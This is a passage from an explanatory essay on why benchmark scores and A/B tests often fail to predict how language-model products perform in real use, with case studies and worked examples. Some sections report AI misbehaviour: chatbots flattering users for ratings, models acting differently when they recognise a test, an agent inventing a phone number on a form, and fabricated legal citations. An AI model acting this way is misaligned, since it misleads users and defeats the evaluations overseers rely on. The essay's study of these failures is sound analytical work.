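People may like a flattering answer when they read it, so a test based on their approval can reward flattery. If the insurer's chatbot began telling customers their claims would probably succeed, its ratings might rise that week, but the complaints would arrive months later. An A/B test can detect delayed harm only if the company runs it long enough and measures an outcome that reflects the harm.

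Faults can also appear after a model has passed its tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse and that its evaluations had missed them. Such faults are hard to detect from average scores. A fault that spoils 2% of requests, for example, lowers the average by at most two points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But if the fault always affects the same servers or the same kind of request, some users may get bad answers repeatedly.

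### Before-and-after and observational studies

A company that can't assign users at random can compare the outcome before and after it introduces a system. Reiter describes one such study, by Francesco Moramarco, on software that drafts summaries of medical consultations. Moramarco measured how long 20 clinicians took to write their own summaries, then how long they took to correct the software's drafts over seven months. Both measurements came from consultations with real patients.

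Correcting the drafts was 9% faster than writing the summaries. If a summary takes five minutes, that saves 27 seconds, and Reiter doubts that such a small gain would cover the software's cost. In a check of 20 summaries of each kind, those that began as drafts had slightly fewer mistakes, but 20 is too few to establish a difference in accuracy.

Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the 9% came from the software. The clinicians may have had simpler consultations in the later months, or a change in record-keeping rules may have shortened every summary. Moramarco could have accounted for such changes by also timing similar clinicians who worked without the software during the same period.

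The study also tested only one system, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring one would have saved more time. Moramarco and colleagues had compared several systems in 2022 by having clinicians correct the systems' summaries of consultations with actors. The results could show which system's drafts needed the least correction, but the clinicians worked outside their normal day and without a patient waiting.

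Some studies measure a deployed system without comparing it to anything. Reiter describes a system that alerts bank staff to news about companies that have borrowed money. People classified 3,500 of its alerts and found that 23% contained new and useful information, so staff must read about four alerts to find a useful one. This figure does not show how much important news the system missed, or whether staff would have found the useful items anyway.

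### Records of failed deployments

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good scores did not lead to good results, and describes three recurring types of failure.

"Proxy displacement" occurs when developers measure something easy in place of what matters. One programme chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients with the same risk score as white patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, because cost was a poor measure of need. In a legal case, lawyers relied on six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up and formatted plausibly.

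"Temporal collapse" means treating a short-term result as a lasting one. Trials of mental health chatbots found that symptoms eased after two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed. Similarly, students may hand in better work when they use an AI assistant but do no better when they later work without it.

"Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides poor results for some people or places. IBM's Watson for Oncology was trained on a few invented cases and the treatment preferences of one institution. Clinicians reportedly judged some of its recommendations unsafe.

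These 28 cases are useful for deciding what to check before a launch, but they can't show how often high-scoring systems fail, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them for having failed. Twenty-eight failures would be a high rate among 40 deployments but a low one among 4,000. A list of failures therefore can't support Mondal and Bhardwaj's claim that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic.

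Several of the cases are also weak evidence about deployed language systems. Some involve chest X-rays or heart monitors, and others aren't deployments at all. For example, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer from older research on memory that AI-written summaries may make students remember less.

### Tests built from real use

Public tests are often of little use to practitioners who want to evaluate their own products. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), people who work on language-model products described automated tests, including leaderboards, BLEU and judge models, as often "bordering on useless" in production. A developer can bring an offline test closer to live use by building it from real requests.

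According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the makers of the code editor Cursor noticed that models' public benchmark scores no longer matched what developers thought of the models, so they made their own test, CursorBench. Epoch AI reports that CursorBench's tasks come from real Cursor sessions and are deliberately ambiguous. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will challenge that assumption.

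Cursor combines this offline test with live experiments, so it can check whether the two agree. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the tasks or the live data. Cursor also develops its own model, Composer, which gives it an interest in how the test ranks models.

Real requests alone may contain too few of the rare cases that do the most damage. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) therefore mixes real prompts with some written by experts and others generated by software to fill gaps. About 65% of the test set stays the same between rounds so that scores remain comparable, and the rest changes to keep up with the subject. A separate score for the real prompts would predict live accuracy better than the overall score.

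Developers can also replay stored conversations. They cut off each conversation before one of the model's replies, have a new model write that reply, and grade it. OpenAI has run evaluations of this kind on production conversations. The method covers requests that no test writer would think of, but it tests only one reply at a time. The user's later messages were responses to the old model, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have continued with the new one.

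A replay may also leave out information that affects the reply. Wang (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that a model can answer the same benchmark question quite differently in a blank session than in a logged-in user's session, where it uses information about that user. The answer can also differ between users.

### Users who adapt to the model

People change what they ask when a model improves, so even a perfect sample of last month's requests may not represent next month's. Suppose the insurer's old and new chatbots perform as follows:

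| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy questions | 90% | 92% |
| Right on hard questions | 50% | 70% |
| Right on last month's questions (80% easy) | 82% | 87.6% |
| Right on what its own users ask | 82% (80% easy) | 78.8% (40% easy) |

The new chatbot is better on both kinds of question and scores higher on the offline test. But its users learn that it can handle hard questions and ask more hard questions as a result. Its live success rate is therefore lower than the old chatbot's, so an A/B test of success rates would favour the worse chatbot. Here the insurer should instead compare how many customers' problems each chatbot solves, or how many customers still have to phone.

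*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which an offline test and an A/B test must rank two models in the same order. An offline test compares the models on the same prompts, while an A/B test compares each model on the prompts that its own users write. A company can estimate the quantities in the condition from past data, without launching the new model. If it can't show that the condition holds, it needs a live test.

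A short A/B test may miss the effect because users need time to discover what a new model can do. In its first few days, the insurer's new chatbot would still receive mostly easy questions, so it would appear to outperform the old one.

### Models that recognise a test

Offline tests also predict real use less accurately if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group Apollo have all documented this pattern in recent models. A chatbot that keeps customers' details private in 99.9% of test conversations but only 99% of real ones would leak them ten times as often as its score suggests.

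Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use by giving it the same task with different labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. These labels are an imperfect substitute for the real situations, because a model may treat being told that a user is real as a sign of a test.

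*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also uses a judge model to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. A developer could check a benchmark the same way before relying on it. If the judge can easily distinguish the benchmark's items from real requests, the model under test may be able to as well. Items taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, which is another reason to use them.

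When a model recognises that it is being tested, the problem is more serious for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But its success doesn't establish that it will try as hard or be as careful in ordinary use.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue for adding what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task and closely study what it does. The task usually takes place outside a sealed test environment. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a login check that only a human can pass.

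In their first such evaluation, the researchers had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple breathing-exercise app for iPhones and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

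People intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these necessary, and the fifth came after the agent lost track of login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision.

An automatic benchmark could have scored this run too low or too high. A strict one might have failed the agent because it needed help with Apple's security checks. One that checked only the final result would have passed it and missed several faults, including an app sound switch that does nothing and a phone number the agent made up when Apple's form required one.

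The researchers had told the agent that it was in a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They suspect this encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking for one. The test may therefore have caused a fault that would be less common in ordinary use.

A single live run can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not how reliably it does it. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. A single run also can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Repeating the task 100 times would cost about $100,000 and require Apple to review 100 trivial apps.

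### Results that never appear

Companies choose which live results to publish and have little reason to publish disappointing ones, so published gains are larger on average than the true gains. Suppose a change truly raises sales by 1%, and each live test of it has a standard error of 1%. If companies publish only statistically significant gains, about one test in six will qualify, and the average published gain will be about 2.5%.

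An offline score can also look like a better predictor than it is when only successful models are counted. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) describes charts in which Airbnb's offline score and its bookings both improve over time. It also reports that the engineers' failed attempts outnumbered their successes. A company normally launches a model only if it does well both offline and live, so a chart of launched models will show both measures rising even if one doesn't predict the other. The failed attempts would be more informative, especially those that scored well offline and then lost bookings.

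Companies rarely learn that an offline test has rejected a change that would have helped users, because rejected changes seldom reach a live test. Etsy's System 3 had the lowest BLEU score of the three finalists, so it would not have gone live if BLEU had been the only test. To find out how often this happens, a company can occasionally run A/B tests on safe changes that failed its offline test.
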